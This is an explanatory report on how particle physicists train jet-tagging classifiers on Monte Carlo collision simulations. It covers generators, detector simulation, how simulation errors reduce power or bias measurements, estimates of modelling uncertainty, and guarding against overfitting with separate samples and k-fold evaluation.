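# Classifiers trained on Monte Carlo simulation: how errors in the simulation bias results and how to guard against it

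## Simulated collisions and the classifiers trained on them

Particle physicists use neural networks and other classifiers to sort the products of high-energy collisions, for instance to separate the few that contain a top quark from the many that contain only lighter particles. They train these classifiers on simulated collisions, in which the program records what produced each particle, and then apply them to real collisions, which have no such record. The simulation only approximates nature, so a classifier trained on it can perform worse on real data than on simulated data, or bias measurements that rely on it. Most research on this problem concerns the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at the European laboratory CERN, and its two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS.

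The simulations are called Monte Carlo because they draw random numbers. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for the outcome of a collision, so the program draws possible outcomes until the sample is large enough to compare with measurement. Physicists call each outcome, simulated or recorded, an event. *G4HepEm* (Novák, Hahnfeld and Morgan, 2026) reports that the experiments typically produce two to three times as many simulated events as recorded ones, to keep the random scatter of the simulation small.

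### From two protons to a detector signal

The event generator is the part of the simulation that produces the particles of a collision. Bothmann, Flower and colleagues (2024), in *Event generation with Sherpa 3*, list Herwig, Pythia and Sherpa as the three large generator projects. All three split a collision into stages by energy, start with the most energetic stage and pass its output down the chain. Physicists understand the first stages best and the last ones least, so later stages rely less on calculation and more on adjustable models.

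First comes the hard scattering. A proton consists of quarks and gluons, collectively partons, and in a violent collision one parton from each proton meets the other and produces a few energetic particles, such as a top quark and its antiparticle. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force between quarks and gluons, supplies the probability of this step. At high energy the force is weak enough for theorists to expand the probability in powers of its strength and to compute the first term or two (leading order and next-to-leading order). The rate of the process, its cross-section, is then

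σ = Σ ∫ dx_a dx_b f_a(x_a) f_b(x_b) σ̂_ab,

where the sum runs over the types of parton a and b, σ̂_ab is the calculated cross-section for those two partons, and f_a(x_a) is the density of partons of type a that carry a fraction x_a of the proton's momentum. The densities and the strength of the force come from measurements; the rest is calculation. Some processes of interest occur in as few as one collision in 10¹⁵, according to the review *General-purpose event generators for LHC physics* (2011), so users choose the process in advance and the generator produces only events of that kind.

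The energetic quarks and gluons then radiate gluons, much as accelerated charges radiate light, and those gluons radiate in turn or split into quark–antiquark pairs. This cascade is the parton shower. The generator builds it as a random chain, adding one parton at a time with a probability that depends only on the current state, from the energy of the hard scattering down to about 1 GeV, roughly the mass energy of a proton. The branching probabilities come from an approximation to QCD that keeps only the dominant terms, and this allows generators to build the shower in different ways. Pythia orders the emissions by transverse momentum, the momentum at right angles to the beam. Herwig's traditional shower orders them by angle, and *The Physics of Herwig 7* (Bellm, Bewick et al., 2025) describes a second one, a dipole shower, in which pairs of partons radiate together. Other partons from the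 same two protons may also collide, and for the softer of these collisions the generators rely on models with adjustable parameters.

Near 1 GeV the strong force becomes too strong for the expansion to work. Quarks and gluons never reach a detector singly because they bind into hadrons, such as pions and protons. Nobody can yet calculate this transition from first principles, so the generators switch to a hadronisation model. In the string model, which Pythia uses, the field between a quark and an antiquark behaves like a stretched string whose energy grows in proportion to its length. As the two fly apart, the string snaps, the stored energy creates a new quark and antiquark at the broken ends, and the process repeats until only hadrons remain. The cluster model, the default in Herwig and Sherpa, splits every leftover gluon into a quark and an antiquark, groups neighbouring partons into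 clusters with no net colour (the charge on which the strong force acts), and lets the clusters decay into hadrons. Many of these hadrons are unstable, and further models handle their decays.

Both hadronisation models are inspired by QCD but not derived from it, and both contain parameters that physicists must fit to collider data. Pythia has about a hundred adjustable parameters across all its stages, according to *A comprehensive guide to the physics and usage of PYTHIA 8.3* (2022). A fitted set of values is called a tune. To a good approximation, hadronisation depends only on the system of partons that enters it, not on how that system was produced, so a tune to one kind of collision carries over to others. Even a good tune may be inaccurate for quantities outside the fit, such as subtle correlations among the particles of a jet. According to *Quantum Simulation of Hadronization* (2026),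 cluster models have over time acquired string-like properties and string models cluster-like ones, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that both are right than it would be if they were independent.

Physicists can mix the ingredients to some extent. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger*, simulated collisions that produce two jets in seven different configurations, drawing on these options:

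| Generator | Parton shower | Hadronisation model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | ordered by transverse momentum | string |
| Herwig | ordered by angle, or dipole | cluster, or string through an interface |
| Sherpa | dipole, ordered by transverse momentum | cluster, or string through an interface |

Switching between Sherpa's two hadronisation models leaves everything before hadronisation the same, so any difference in the output comes from the hadronisation model alone. Switching from Pythia to Herwig changes the shower model as well.

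The generator outputs a list of particles as they would be before reaching the detector. Detector simulation turns this list into something comparable with recorded data. The standard program for detailed work is Geant4, which moves each particle through a model of the detector in small steps and randomly samples its interactions with the material. Another program simulates the response of the electronics, and the result passes through the same reconstruction software as real events. Electrons, positrons and photons take up 60–80% of the computing time in LHC detector simulations, even though the interactions of electrons and photons form a small, well-defined set. Novák and colleagues report that before the LHC's third run, which began in 2022, detector simulation used about 38% of all ATLAS processor time, more than event generation, reconstruction and analysis combined. The simulation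 still doesn't match the real detector perfectly, so ATLAS corrects its simulated events afterwards to make energy scales and detection efficiencies agree with data.

This expense explains the demand for shortcuts. ATLAS has a fast simulation, AtlFast3, that replaces Geant4 in most of the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures energy by absorbing particles. It needs about 20% of the processor time of the full simulation, according to *Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment* (2024). Researchers outside the collaborations often use something far simpler, the program Delphes, which de Favereau, Delaere and colleagues (2013), in *DELPHES 3*, designed for theorists' studies. It skips the interactions with matter and blurs each particle's energy E at random by a width σ given by

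(σ/E)² = (S/√E)² + (N/E)² + C²,

where S, N and C are constants, set separately for the two types of calorimeter, that stand for statistical fluctuations, electronic noise and a floor that does not shrink with energy. The simplifications are considerable. By default a pion leaves all its energy in the calorimeter for hadrons, although real pions deposit a good part of it in the one for electrons and photons, and the program assumes that the tracker measures directions perfectly. De Favereau and colleagues themselves rule it out for advanced detector studies. A classifier study that uses Delphes can therefore compare one generator with another, but it has little to tell about errors in the simulation of a real detector.

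### Jets, labels and taggers

Most emissions in a parton shower are low in energy or nearly parallel to the parent, so an energetic quark or gluon ends up as a narrow spray of hadrons, called a jet. Jets have no sharp edges, so physicists use a jet algorithm to define which particles belong together. ATLAS and CMS mostly use the anti-k_t algorithm, with a radius parameter that sets how wide a jet can be. A heavy particle that decays into several quarks, such as a top quark, can also appear as one jet if it moves so fast that its decay products overlap.

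A jet tagger is a classifier that infers what kind of particle started a jet. Gluon jets are on average wider than quark jets and contain more particles, each with less energy. A bottom quark forms a hadron that lives for about 1.5 picoseconds and travels a few millimetres before it decays, so its jet contains tracks that start away from the collision point. A fast top quark decays into three quarks and leaves three dense cores inside one wide jet. These differences are statistical, and many jets are ambiguous.

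Training such a classifier requires labeled examples, which simulation supplies. Nobody can see the original parton in a recorded jet, but the event record of a simulated jet lists every intermediate particle, and a rule turns that list into a label. For its quark/gluon tagger, ATLAS builds a jet from the generated particles, before any detector effects, finds the highest-energy parton associated with it, and transfers that parton's type to the matching reconstructed jet. Fewer than 1% of jets remain without a label. The label is a convention applied to a simulated shower, so a similar jet may get a different label from a generator with a different shower. Simulation can also produce large training sets. In *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2024) trained its taggers on about nine million jets, half of them from top quarks.

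That study compared two kinds of input. The older kind is a small set of hand-built quantities, fifteen in this study, each a formula that physicists designed to take different values for top jets and ordinary ones. For example, the N-subjettiness quantities measure how well N narrow beams describe a jet, which depends on how many cores the jet has. The newer kind is a list of the jet's constituents, up to 80 per jet, with the energy and direction of each, or around 200 numbers for an average jet. Every hand-built quantity is a function of the constituents, so the full list contains at least as much information, and a network that reads it can in principle separate the classes better. However, physicists can compare the fifteen distributions with recorded data one at a time, and no comparable check exists for a distribution in 200 dimensions.

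### Scores, working points and the best possible classifier

A tagger gives each jet a score, which is higher for jets that look more like the class of interest, the signal. All other jets are background. Some taggers have several outputs. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) describes GN2, a network the collaboration built to find jets from bottom quarks. GN2 gives each jet four probabilities (bottom, charm, tau lepton and light), and a formula combines them into one score. Analysts choose a threshold on the score, the working point, and accept the jets above it. The signal efficiency ε_S is the fraction of signal jets accepted, and the background efficiency ε_B is the fraction of background jets accepted. The background rejection is 1/ε_B.

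In a sample of 1,000 signal jets and 100,000 background jets, a tagger with a rejection of 100 at a signal efficiency of 50% accepts 500 signal jets and 1,000 background jets. This selection raises the signal fraction from about 1% to a third.

Moving the threshold trades signal efficiency against rejection. Plotting ε_S against ε_B for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is called the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal jet scores higher than a randomly chosen background jet, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks* (2026), a jet's particle count alone separated simulated gluon jets from quark jets with an AUC between 0.783 and 0.841, depending on the jets' transverse momentum. Two taggers with equal AUC can have different rejections at the threshold an analysis uses, so physicists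 usually report both AUC and rejection.

Let x be everything a tagger receives about a jet, and let p_S(x) and p_B(x) be the probability densities of x for signal and background jets. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best selection accepts jets whose likelihood ratio r(x) = p_S(x)/p_B(x) exceeds a threshold. No other selection based on x with the same signal efficiency accepts less background.

Ordinary training leads towards this ratio. With equal numbers of signal and background jets and the usual cross-entropy loss, training adjusts the score s(x), a number between 0 and 1, to minimise the sum over all x of

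−p_S(x) log s(x) − p_B(x) log(1 − s(x)).

At each x the minimum lies where p_S/s = p_B/(1 − s), which gives s = p_S/(p_S + p_B) = r/(1 + r). Because s increases with r, a threshold on the score selects the same jets as a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Unequal numbers of signal and background jets change the formula but not the ordering. A perfectly trained classifier therefore learns a function of the likelihood ratio in the simulation it trained on, not the one in nature.

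Physicists can compute the likelihood ratio for a single quantity directly by filling one histogram for each class and dividing. They cannot do this for whole jets, because a generator produces samples but no formula for their probability distribution, so they train a network on the samples instead. *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2025) tests how close existing taggers come to the best possible performance by comparing them with optimal curves derived using generative models (networks trained to produce jets like the simulated ones).

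### Connecting simulation to recorded data

A physicist measuring the rate of top-quark production, for example, needs the tagger's efficiency to convert a count of accepted jets into a cross-section. That efficiency depends on quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the strength of the strong force in the parton shower and the energy calibration of the calorimeter. These are called nuisance parameters because they affect the prediction but are not what the physicist wants to measure. The choice between the string and cluster models is also uncertain, but there is no natural range of values between them.

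Physicists can test the simulated efficiency against recorded data in a control region, a selection of events whose composition they know well from other evidence. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) points out that a check of signal efficiency needs a selection that yields fairly pure signal jets without using the tagger itself. For GN2, ATLAS measured the efficiency for bottom and charm jets in events with a top-quark pair, and the rate of wrongly accepted light jets in events with a Z boson.

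Such a comparison gives a scale factor, the efficiency measured in recorded data divided by the efficiency in simulation. If the tagger in the example above accepted 45% of signal jets in recorded data and 50% in simulation, its signal scale factor would be 0.9, and the physicist would expect 450 accepted signal jets instead of 500. If it accepted 1.2% of background jets instead of 1%, its background scale factor would be 1.2, and the physicist would expect 1,200 accepted background jets instead of 1,000. Some publications, including the ATLAS study of top tagging, define the ratio as simulation over data. In this report, a scale factor below 1 always means that the tagger accepts a smaller fraction of jets in recorded data than in simulation.

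## How a wrong simulation causes lost power or a wrong result

An imperfect simulation can harm a measurement in two ways. It can reduce the measurement's power, meaning that the classifier separates signal from background less well than the best possible classifier would, so the result is right on average but less precise. It can also bias the result, making it systematically wrong, for instance by giving a cross-section that is too large. Bias is the more serious problem because recording more collisions makes up for lost power but does not reduce bias. Which of the two occurs depends on what the physicist used the simulation for.

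### Training and predicting

*A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches* (Nachman, 2019) distinguishes three probability densities for an event x. The network learns from events with density p_train(x). The physicist then uses a simulated sample with density p_prediction(x) to predict how many events will pass the selection. Real events follow p_true(x). Most analyses use one simulation for both training and prediction, so a single flaw can both reduce power and make the result wrong, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

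The argument for keeping them apart has four steps.

1. Training ends before the analysis of the data begins. From then on the network is a fixed function, and the same event always gets the same score. Nachman compares it to the jet mass, which is also a complicated function of many measured particles. Nobody assigns an uncertainty to the definition of jet mass.
2. Suppose the recorded data contain S signal and B background events. The selection accepts on average N = ε_S S + ε_B B of them, where ε_S and ε_B are the efficiencies for real events. These depend on the function, the threshold and p_true. The training simulation matters only because it led to this function and not another.
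3. To recover S, the physicist subtracts the expected background and divides by the expected signal efficiency. With predicted efficiencies ε′_S and ε′_B, and B known, the estimate is Ŝ = (N − ε′_B B)/ε′_S.
4. If the predicted efficiencies equal the real ones, Ŝ equals S on average. This holds for any function that accepts some signal, including a badly trained one.

So a difference between p_train and p_true costs power, and a difference between p_prediction and p_true causes bias. Putting the expression for N into the estimate gives the size of the bias:

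Ŝ − S = S (ε_S/ε′_S − 1) + B (ε_B − ε′_B)/ε′_S.

The second term grows with B, so a search for a rare signal under a large background is especially vulnerable. A small error in the background efficiency, multiplied by a large B, can exceed the whole signal.

Lost power and bias also call for different checks. Retraining the network from other random starting weights shows how much its performance varies by chance, but for an ordinary selection Nachman does not count that spread as an uncertainty on the result. To look for bias, the physicist keeps the network fixed and varies the simulated events that go into it. Ghosh (2024), in *Uncertainties in the era of ML*, similarly tells students that when an analysis fills a histogram with the classifier's scores, a worse classifier lowers the sensitivity but the uncertainties remain correct. This holds as long as the simulation predicts the histogram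 correctly.

### Lost power without bias

In a simple example, each event has two features, each with unit variance. Background events centre on the origin. Real signal events centre on (2, 0), but the simulation centres them on (1.41, 1.41). The simulation gets the signal's distance from the background right, but its direction is wrong by 45 degrees.

The likelihood ratio in this simulation rises with the sum of the two features, so the trained classifier in effect ranks events by their position along the diagonal. The best classifier for real events would use only the first feature. Real signal events lie on average 2 × cos 45° = 1.41 along the diagonal, so a threshold at 1.41 accepts half of them and 7.9% of the background, a rejection of about 13. The best classifier accepts half the signal with a threshold at 2 on the first feature, where only 2.28% of the background passes, a rejection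 of 44.

Suppose the data contain 100 signal and 10,000 background events. The best classifier accepts about 50 signal and 228 background events. The random scatter of the total count is √278 ≈ 17, and dividing by the signal efficiency of 50% gives a measurement of 100 ± 33. The wrongly trained classifier accepts 50 signal and 786 background events, which gives 100 ± 58. This measurement is still centred on the right value, but matching the best classifier's precision would take about three times as much data.

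This assumes that the physicist knows the real efficiencies. On simulated signal, the same threshold accepts 72% of events instead of the real 50%. A physicist who used the simulated efficiency would divide 50 accepted signal events by 0.72 and report 69 instead of 100. Training the classifier on the wrong simulation does not bias the average result, but using the same simulation to predict the efficiency makes the result 31% too low.

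In *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics*, Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson (2021) tested a similar case, with signal and background on opposite sides of the origin and an unknown angle as the nuisance parameter. A classifier built for 45 degrees had an AUC of 0.978 on data generated at that angle and 0.924 on data generated at 90 degrees. The fit still returned the true signal strength, because it compared the scores with predictions for every possible angle, but it allowed a wider range of values.

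### Bias with a perfect ordering

The reverse can also happen, where the simulation is wrong but the classifier loses no power. Suppose events have one feature x, and signal follows N(1, 1), a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. Real background follows N(−0.8, 1), but the simulation draws it from N(−1, 1). The simulated likelihood ratio is exp(2x) and the real one is exp(1.8x − 0.18). Both increase with x, so they rank events in the same order, and no classifier could separate real signal from real background better than the simulated ratio does.

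Suppose the physicist accepts events with x above 1, again with 100 signal and 10,000 background events in the data. Half the signal passes. The simulation predicts that 2.28% of the background passes, but 3.59% actually does. The physicist therefore counts about 409 events, subtracts 228 for the background, divides the remaining 182 or so by 0.5 and reports about 364 signal events instead of 100.

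If the data contained no signal, about 359 events would still pass. That is 132 more than predicted, nearly nine times the expected random scatter of √228 ≈ 15, and it would look like a discovery. Measuring the background efficiency in a control region corrects this. It gives a scale factor of 3.59/2.28 = 1.58 and brings the estimate back to 100. Retraining the network cannot help, because its ordering is already the best possible.

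### Where measured efficiencies are not enough

Sometimes no control region exists. A search for an undiscovered particle has no recorded sample of that particle, so its signal efficiency must come from simulation. More often there is a control region that resembles the selection of interest without matching it, and the physicist uses theory to carry the measurement across. Tackmann (2024), in *Beyond Scale Variations*, shows how much this depends on the correlation between the two predictions. If each has a relative uncertainty δ and their correlation is ρ, the uncertainty on their ratio is

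δ √(2(1 − ρ)).

If δ = 10%, the uncertainty on the ratio is 1% for a correlation of ρ = 99.5%, 2% for ρ = 98%, and 5% for ρ = 87.5%. A physicist who assumes that the uncertainties cancel is therefore claiming to know ρ very precisely.

Selections that reach far into the tail of a distribution are another difficulty. In the example with the shifted background, a tighter threshold makes the simulation's relative error larger:

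| Threshold on x | Background efficiency, simulated | Background efficiency, real | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 1.34 |
| 1 | 2.28% | 3.59% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.135% | 0.256% | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.0032% | 0.0072% | 2.28 |

With 10,000 background events, fewer than one on average passes a threshold of 3, which is too few to measure the scale factor from data at that threshold. Using the scale factor measured at a threshold of 1 would still leave the predicted background 31% too low.

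The argument also changes when physicists use the score's numerical value, not just its ranking of events. Some analyses keep every event and multiply the likelihood ratios computed from the scores. Nachman warns that standard statistical formulas then give biased results wherever the network's output differs from the true ratio, even if the simulation is otherwise perfect. He recommends running many simulated experiments to find the distribution of this product, which again requires a correct p_prediction.

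Reading a score as a probability has a similar problem, because the score depends on the mixture of classes in training. In the one-feature example, the simulated likelihood ratio at x = 2 is about 55. A network trained on equal numbers of signal and background events gives this event a score of 0.98. In data with 100 background events for each signal event, the probability that it is signal is 55/(55 + 100), or 35%. With the real background distribution, the probability is 23%.

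A simple threshold avoids this problem because it depends only on how the classifier ranks events, but the result still depends on the make-up of the background. Suppose a bottom-quark tagger accepts 10% of charm jets and 1% of light jets. The overall background efficiency is 1.9% if charm jets make up a tenth of the background and 2.8% if they make up a fifth. Simulating the wrong mixture therefore biases the result even when both efficiencies are right.

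### Scale variations and tune variations

When physicists can't determine an efficiency from data, they must estimate how far the simulation could be from nature. Common ways to estimate this modelling uncertainty are to vary the scales in the calculation, vary the generator's tune, and compare two generators.

Scale variation estimates the uncertainty from the missing terms of the QCD calculation. A calculation that stops after one or two terms depends on two arbitrary energies. The renormalisation scale is the energy at which the calculation evaluates the strength of the strong force, and the factorisation scale separates the proton's internal structure from the hard scattering. A complete calculation would depend on neither, so the remaining dependence gives a rough indication of the size of the missing terms. By convention, physicists calculate predictions with each scale halved, unchanged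 and doubled, leave out the two combinations in which one scale is halved and the other doubled, and take the spread of the remaining seven as the uncertainty.

Canonero, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *Summary of Aspen discussions on perturbative uncertainties beyond 7-point variations*, explain why this can fail badly. If the leading-order rate is proportional to the n-th power of the strong coupling α_s, changing the renormalisation scale by a factor k multiplies the rate by approximately

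(1 − α_s b₀ ln k²)ⁿ, with b₀ ≈ 0.6.

For α_s = 0.118 and k = 2, each power of α_s changes the rate by about 10%. Some processes, such as the production of several W or Z bosons, have n = 0 at leading order, so changing the renormalisation scale has no effect even though the calculation is not exact. For Higgs bosons produced from two gluons, the leading-order prediction is 16.9 picobarns (a unit of cross-section) with an upward uncertainty of 4.5, and the next order gives 39.1. The method is also expected to underestimate the uncertainty for tight selections and for extreme regions of a distribution, which are often the regions a tagger selects.

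Even a scale-variation band of about the right size has no definite statistical meaning. Canonero and colleagues point out that nobody knows which variation factor would correspond to a 68% confidence interval, or whether the errors follow a Gaussian at all. Tackmann raises the more basic objection that the scale has no true value, whereas a missing coefficient in the calculation has one that could in principle be computed. Possibly no choice of scale reproduces the full answer. It therefore makes little sense to profile the scale, which means fitting it to data together with the quantity of interest. Scale variations also don't determine how errors in different parts of a distribution are correlated, and these correlations matter for a tagger because its efficiency depends on the shapes of distributions.

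Tune variations change a generator's adjustable parameters, and there are many ways to choose the variations. *Phenomenological investigation of order statistics for multi-jet events* (2026) compares Pythia's Monash tune with one CMS tune and one ATLAS tune and takes the largest shift in each histogram bin. *Investigation of Monte Carlo Uncertainties on Higgs Boson searches using Jet Substructure* (2012) varies combinations of Herwig parameters until the fit to the tuning data worsens by a fixed amount. *Comparing particle multiplicity predictions* (2025) varies parameters within physically reasonable ranges, since generator manuals do not always give uncertainties.

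Tuning at least relies on measurements. *Tuning Pythia for Forward Physics Experiments* (2023) widens the range of one parameter until the predictions cover 68% of the data points, which gives a range of 0.26 to 1.27. But changing a model's parameters cannot reveal what the model leaves out. *A Bayesian tune of the Herwig Monte Carlo event generator* (2023) computes a full probability distribution for the parameters, yet the average p-value, a measure of agreement with the data, rises only from 0.095 to 0.133, and most observables still have low p-values. In such cases, the uncertainty on the parameters can be small while the model is still wrong.

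### Comparing two generators

To test the model itself, physicists usually simulate the same process with a second generator, for example Herwig in addition to Pythia. They apply the same fixed classifier to both samples and treat the difference as an uncertainty, called a two-point uncertainty. This uncertainty can be large. In *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (Ghosh and Nachman, 2021), the background rejection of a W boson tagger trained on Pythia jets differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig at a signal efficiency of 10%.

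How to turn the difference into a standard deviation is a matter of convention. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) gives three formulas, depending on how the physicist regards the models, and calls them ballpark estimates. *Report of the QCD Working Group*, written for experiments at LEP, the electron–positron collider that preceded the LHC, takes half the difference. If one generator gives a background efficiency of 2% and the other 3%, the conventions give:

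| Convention | Formula for a difference d | Uncertainty, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One model preferred | d | 1.00 |
| Two models of equal standing | d/√2 | 0.71 |
| Half the difference | d/2 | 0.50 |
| Two models as extremes | d/√12 | 0.29 |

The largest is more than three times the smallest, and the simulated events themselves give no reason to choose one over another.

Dividing by √2 is the standard way to estimate the error from a random sample of two measurements. *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (Cowan, 2018) shows that an error estimated this way is itself uncertain by about 71%. In Cowan's model, the true deviation divided by the estimated error then follows a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, so the chance of being more than three estimated errors from the truth is about 20%, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian.

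Even this is probably too generous, because two generators are not a random sample. Their developers rely on much of the same theory and tune to much of the same data, so both generators can share an error that comparing them would not reveal. Barlow argues more generally in *Systematic Errors* that any probability attached to the error of a theoretical calculation has to be a subjective judgement, because repeating the calculation always gives the same answer and so cannot show how often it is wrong.

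Tackmann argues that the difference between two calculations of different accuracy cannot be the uncertainty, because perfect agreement would then imply no uncertainty at all. The difference is at best a rough lower limit. In the one-feature example, suppose a second generator puts the background mean at −0.9, halfway between the first generator and nature. It predicts a background efficiency of 2.87%, so the full difference between the generators gives an uncertainty of about 119 signal events, while the actual bias is 264. The estimate would have covered the error only if the second generator happened to lie about as far from the first as nature does. Training a classifier to ignore the difference between the generators, which is one form of decorrelation, can shrink the estimate without shrinking the error.

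Simulation errors are harder to estimate when a classifier has many inputs. A constituent-based top tagger has about 200, and even the simplest description of how their errors vary together requires a covariance matrix with about 20,000 independent entries. Comparing two generators gives only one direction of variation in that space. This direction mixes the effects of the shower, the hadronisation model and the tune, and nature need not lie along it. In 2019 Nachman called estimating such uncertainties the biggest single challenge in using high-dimensional inputs, and had no general method for doing so.

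## Overfitting to a finite simulated sample

Even a simulator that matched nature exactly would supply only a finite number of events, and a network can learn chance features of that sample along with the physics. Physicists call this overfitting or overtraining, but they use the same words for three different problems. The network may memorise individual training events. It may learn artefacts of the way physicists generated the sample. Or it may learn physics that the simulator gets wrong, such as the number of particles that a hadronisation model puts in a gluon jet.

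The usual check for overfitting is to test the network on a validation sample, a set of simulated events kept out of training. This detects only memorising of the training events. If the validation sample comes from the same simulator, it has the same artefacts and wrong physics as the training sample, so a network that relies on them does equally well on both. The ATLAS quark/gluon tagger, for example, showed no overfitting on 102 million jets, yet its scores differed clearly between simulation and recorded data.

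### When memorising causes bias

With unlimited simulated events, cross-entropy training leads to the score r/(1 + r), where r is the likelihood ratio. With a finite sample, training minimises a sum over individual events,

−Σ_signal log s(x_i) − Σ_background log(1 − s(x_j)).

Two events with many measured quantities are almost never identical, so a flexible enough network can bring this sum close to zero by giving every signal event in the training sample a score near 1 and every background event a score near 0. Those scores reflect the labels of particular events, not the likelihood ratio. Networks usually memorise the training sample only partially, but this still makes signal and background look better separated there than in new events.

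Suppose a tagger has a background rejection of 1,000 on its training events and 800 on independent simulated events, and the recorded data contain a million background events and no signal. A physicist who predicts the background from the training events expects 1,000 accepted events but finds about 1,250. The false excess of 250 is nearly eight times the random scatter of √1,000 ≈ 32. Using the independent events raises the prediction to 1,250 and removes the excess. The bias comes entirely from the choice of events for the prediction, since the tagger is the same in both cases. Coadou (2022), in *Boosted decision trees*, therefore states that training events must never enter the final measurement.

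### Training, validation and test samples

Physicists usually divide the simulated events into three samples. The training sample is used to set the network's parameters, the validation sample to guide choices about the network and its training, and the test sample only for the final evaluation (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026, *VERaiPHY*). In its study of top taggers, ATLAS used 9 million jets for training, about 1 million for validation and 3.8 million for testing.

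The samples are independent only if related events stay in the same sample. In *Post-training weight repair for simulation-based inference* (2026), the same simulated collision appears several times, reconstructed with different jet energy calibrations. All versions share an identifier and go into the same sample, because otherwise a network could be trained on one version and tested on a near copy. The study used 20,000 events for training, 2,500 to choose which saved state of the network to keep, another 2,500 to adjust its weights, and three further samples for the final fits.

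Training usually passes through the training sample many times, and each pass is called an epoch. After each epoch, the physicist computes the loss on the training and validation samples. The training loss normally keeps falling, while the validation loss may reach a minimum and then rise as the network memorises more of the training sample. Early stopping means keeping the network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

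A gap between the two curves isn't harmful in itself. Coadou describes a common case in which the curves separate while both are still falling, so the network is memorising some events but also learning patterns that hold for new ones. The best network is then somewhat overtrained, and stopping at the first sign of a gap would lose power. The gap does not bias the result as long as the prediction comes from independent events.

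Overfitting can shrink as a network grows. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this by fitting polynomials to noisy points. The error on new points peaks when the number of coefficients equals the number of points, because the curve must then bend sharply to pass through every point. With more coefficients, many curves pass through all the points, the fitting procedure favours smooth ones, and the error falls again. This second fall, called double descent, seems to matter little for jet taggers, since ATLAS found it changed the loss only at the percent level.

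Lavie and colleagues also suggest that early stopping can keep a network from fitting simulation artefacts too sharply. That may help when the artefacts are subtle and the network learns them late. But learning an artefact also lowers the validation loss, so a physicist can't use that loss to tell when to stop before the network learns the artefact.

### Using every event without scoring it twice

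Simulated events take a lot of computing time to produce, and holding out half of them weakens both the training and the prediction. K-fold evaluation avoids most of this loss. In the simplest version, the physicist trains one network on odd-numbered events and another on even-numbered events, then scores each event with the network that did not train on it. With five folds, each network trains on 80% of the events, and all the events are available for the prediction.

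A fold used to choose when to stop training is no longer independent, so scoring needs a separate fold. With five folds, the physicist can train on three, choose the stopping time on the fourth and score the fifth, then rotate the roles. *Strange quark as a probe for new physics in the Higgs sector* (2022) instead sets aside 10% of the events for testing and divides the rest into odd and even halves, each of which trains one network and validates the other.

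The pooled scores are not fully independent either. Any two networks in a five-fold scheme share most of their training events, and each event helps train the networks that score events in other folds. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) discusses this for searches that train on recorded data. Overfitting does not inflate the significance there, but the p-values remain slightly biased and need to be corrected with simulated experiments.

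Training K networks also helps in choosing a model. A single training can come out unusually good or bad, so Coadou recommends comparing the mean and spread over all K. If rejection varies by 5% between trainings, a 3% gain from one training of a new design is weak evidence that the design is better. To find out how much of the spread comes from the limited size of the training sample, Nachman suggests retraining with the same starting weights on bootstrapped samples, each drawn with replacement from the original sample and equal to it in size.

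### Choices tuned on simulation

Physicists also choose input variables, a stopping time, a score threshold and hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers and the size of each training step. If physicists make these choices by comparing results on one sample, the choices depend partly on random fluctuations in that sample. *Topics in statistical data analysis for high-energy physics* (2010) explains that the chosen network's error rate on that sample is then a biased estimate of its true error rate.

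Suppose a physicist compares 20 networks, all with a true background efficiency of 1%, on a validation sample of 10,000 background events. Each network accepts about 100 events, with a random scatter of 10. The lowest of the 20 counts is about 81 on average, so the network with that count appears to have a background rejection of 123 instead of 100. In recorded data with a million background events, the physicist would expect 8,100 to pass and find 10,000, a false excess of 1,900, although none of the networks memorised anything. A fresh test sample would give the right prediction on average. The example assumes that the 20 counts fluctuate independently. Similar networks accept many of the same events, which makes the bias smaller, and *Topics in statistical data analysis for high-energy physics* notes that physicists often skip the test sample for that reason. Skipping it is riskier for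 a tight selection, where few validation events pass.

Choosing a threshold can introduce the same bias. If the physicist picks the threshold with the largest expected significance s/√b, where s and b are the accepted signal and background, it tends to be one where the simulated background is low by chance. Trying many sets of input variables and keeping the best also introduces this bias. Making fewer comparisons can reduce it. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) finds that the best training settings for jet taggers change predictably with network and sample size, so physicists can tune small networks and calculate the settings for large ones.

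A separate test sample corrects for these fluctuations but not for errors in the simulator's physics. A physicist who tunes on Pythia events selects the network that performs best on Pythia, and testing it on more Pythia events cannot show whether another network would perform better on real data. If one would, the choice reduces statistical power but need not bias the result.

Choices based on the recorded data need another safeguard. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unknown Unknowns* that using the same data to select a model and to draw conclusions from it can bias the result or make its stated uncertainty too small. Many collaborations therefore hide the result until they have finalized the analysis, a practice called blinding.

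### Larger samples and repeated events

Several studies from 2026 measure how much larger samples help. Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million simulated jets of ten types. With N parameters and D different jets, each used once, the validation loss followed

L = L_∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with L_∞ = 0.32, B = 7.22 and β = 0.22. L_∞ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and sample. For a very large network, the last term is about 0.35 at a million jets and 0.13 at 100 million. Because β is small, halving the term takes about 23 times as many jets.

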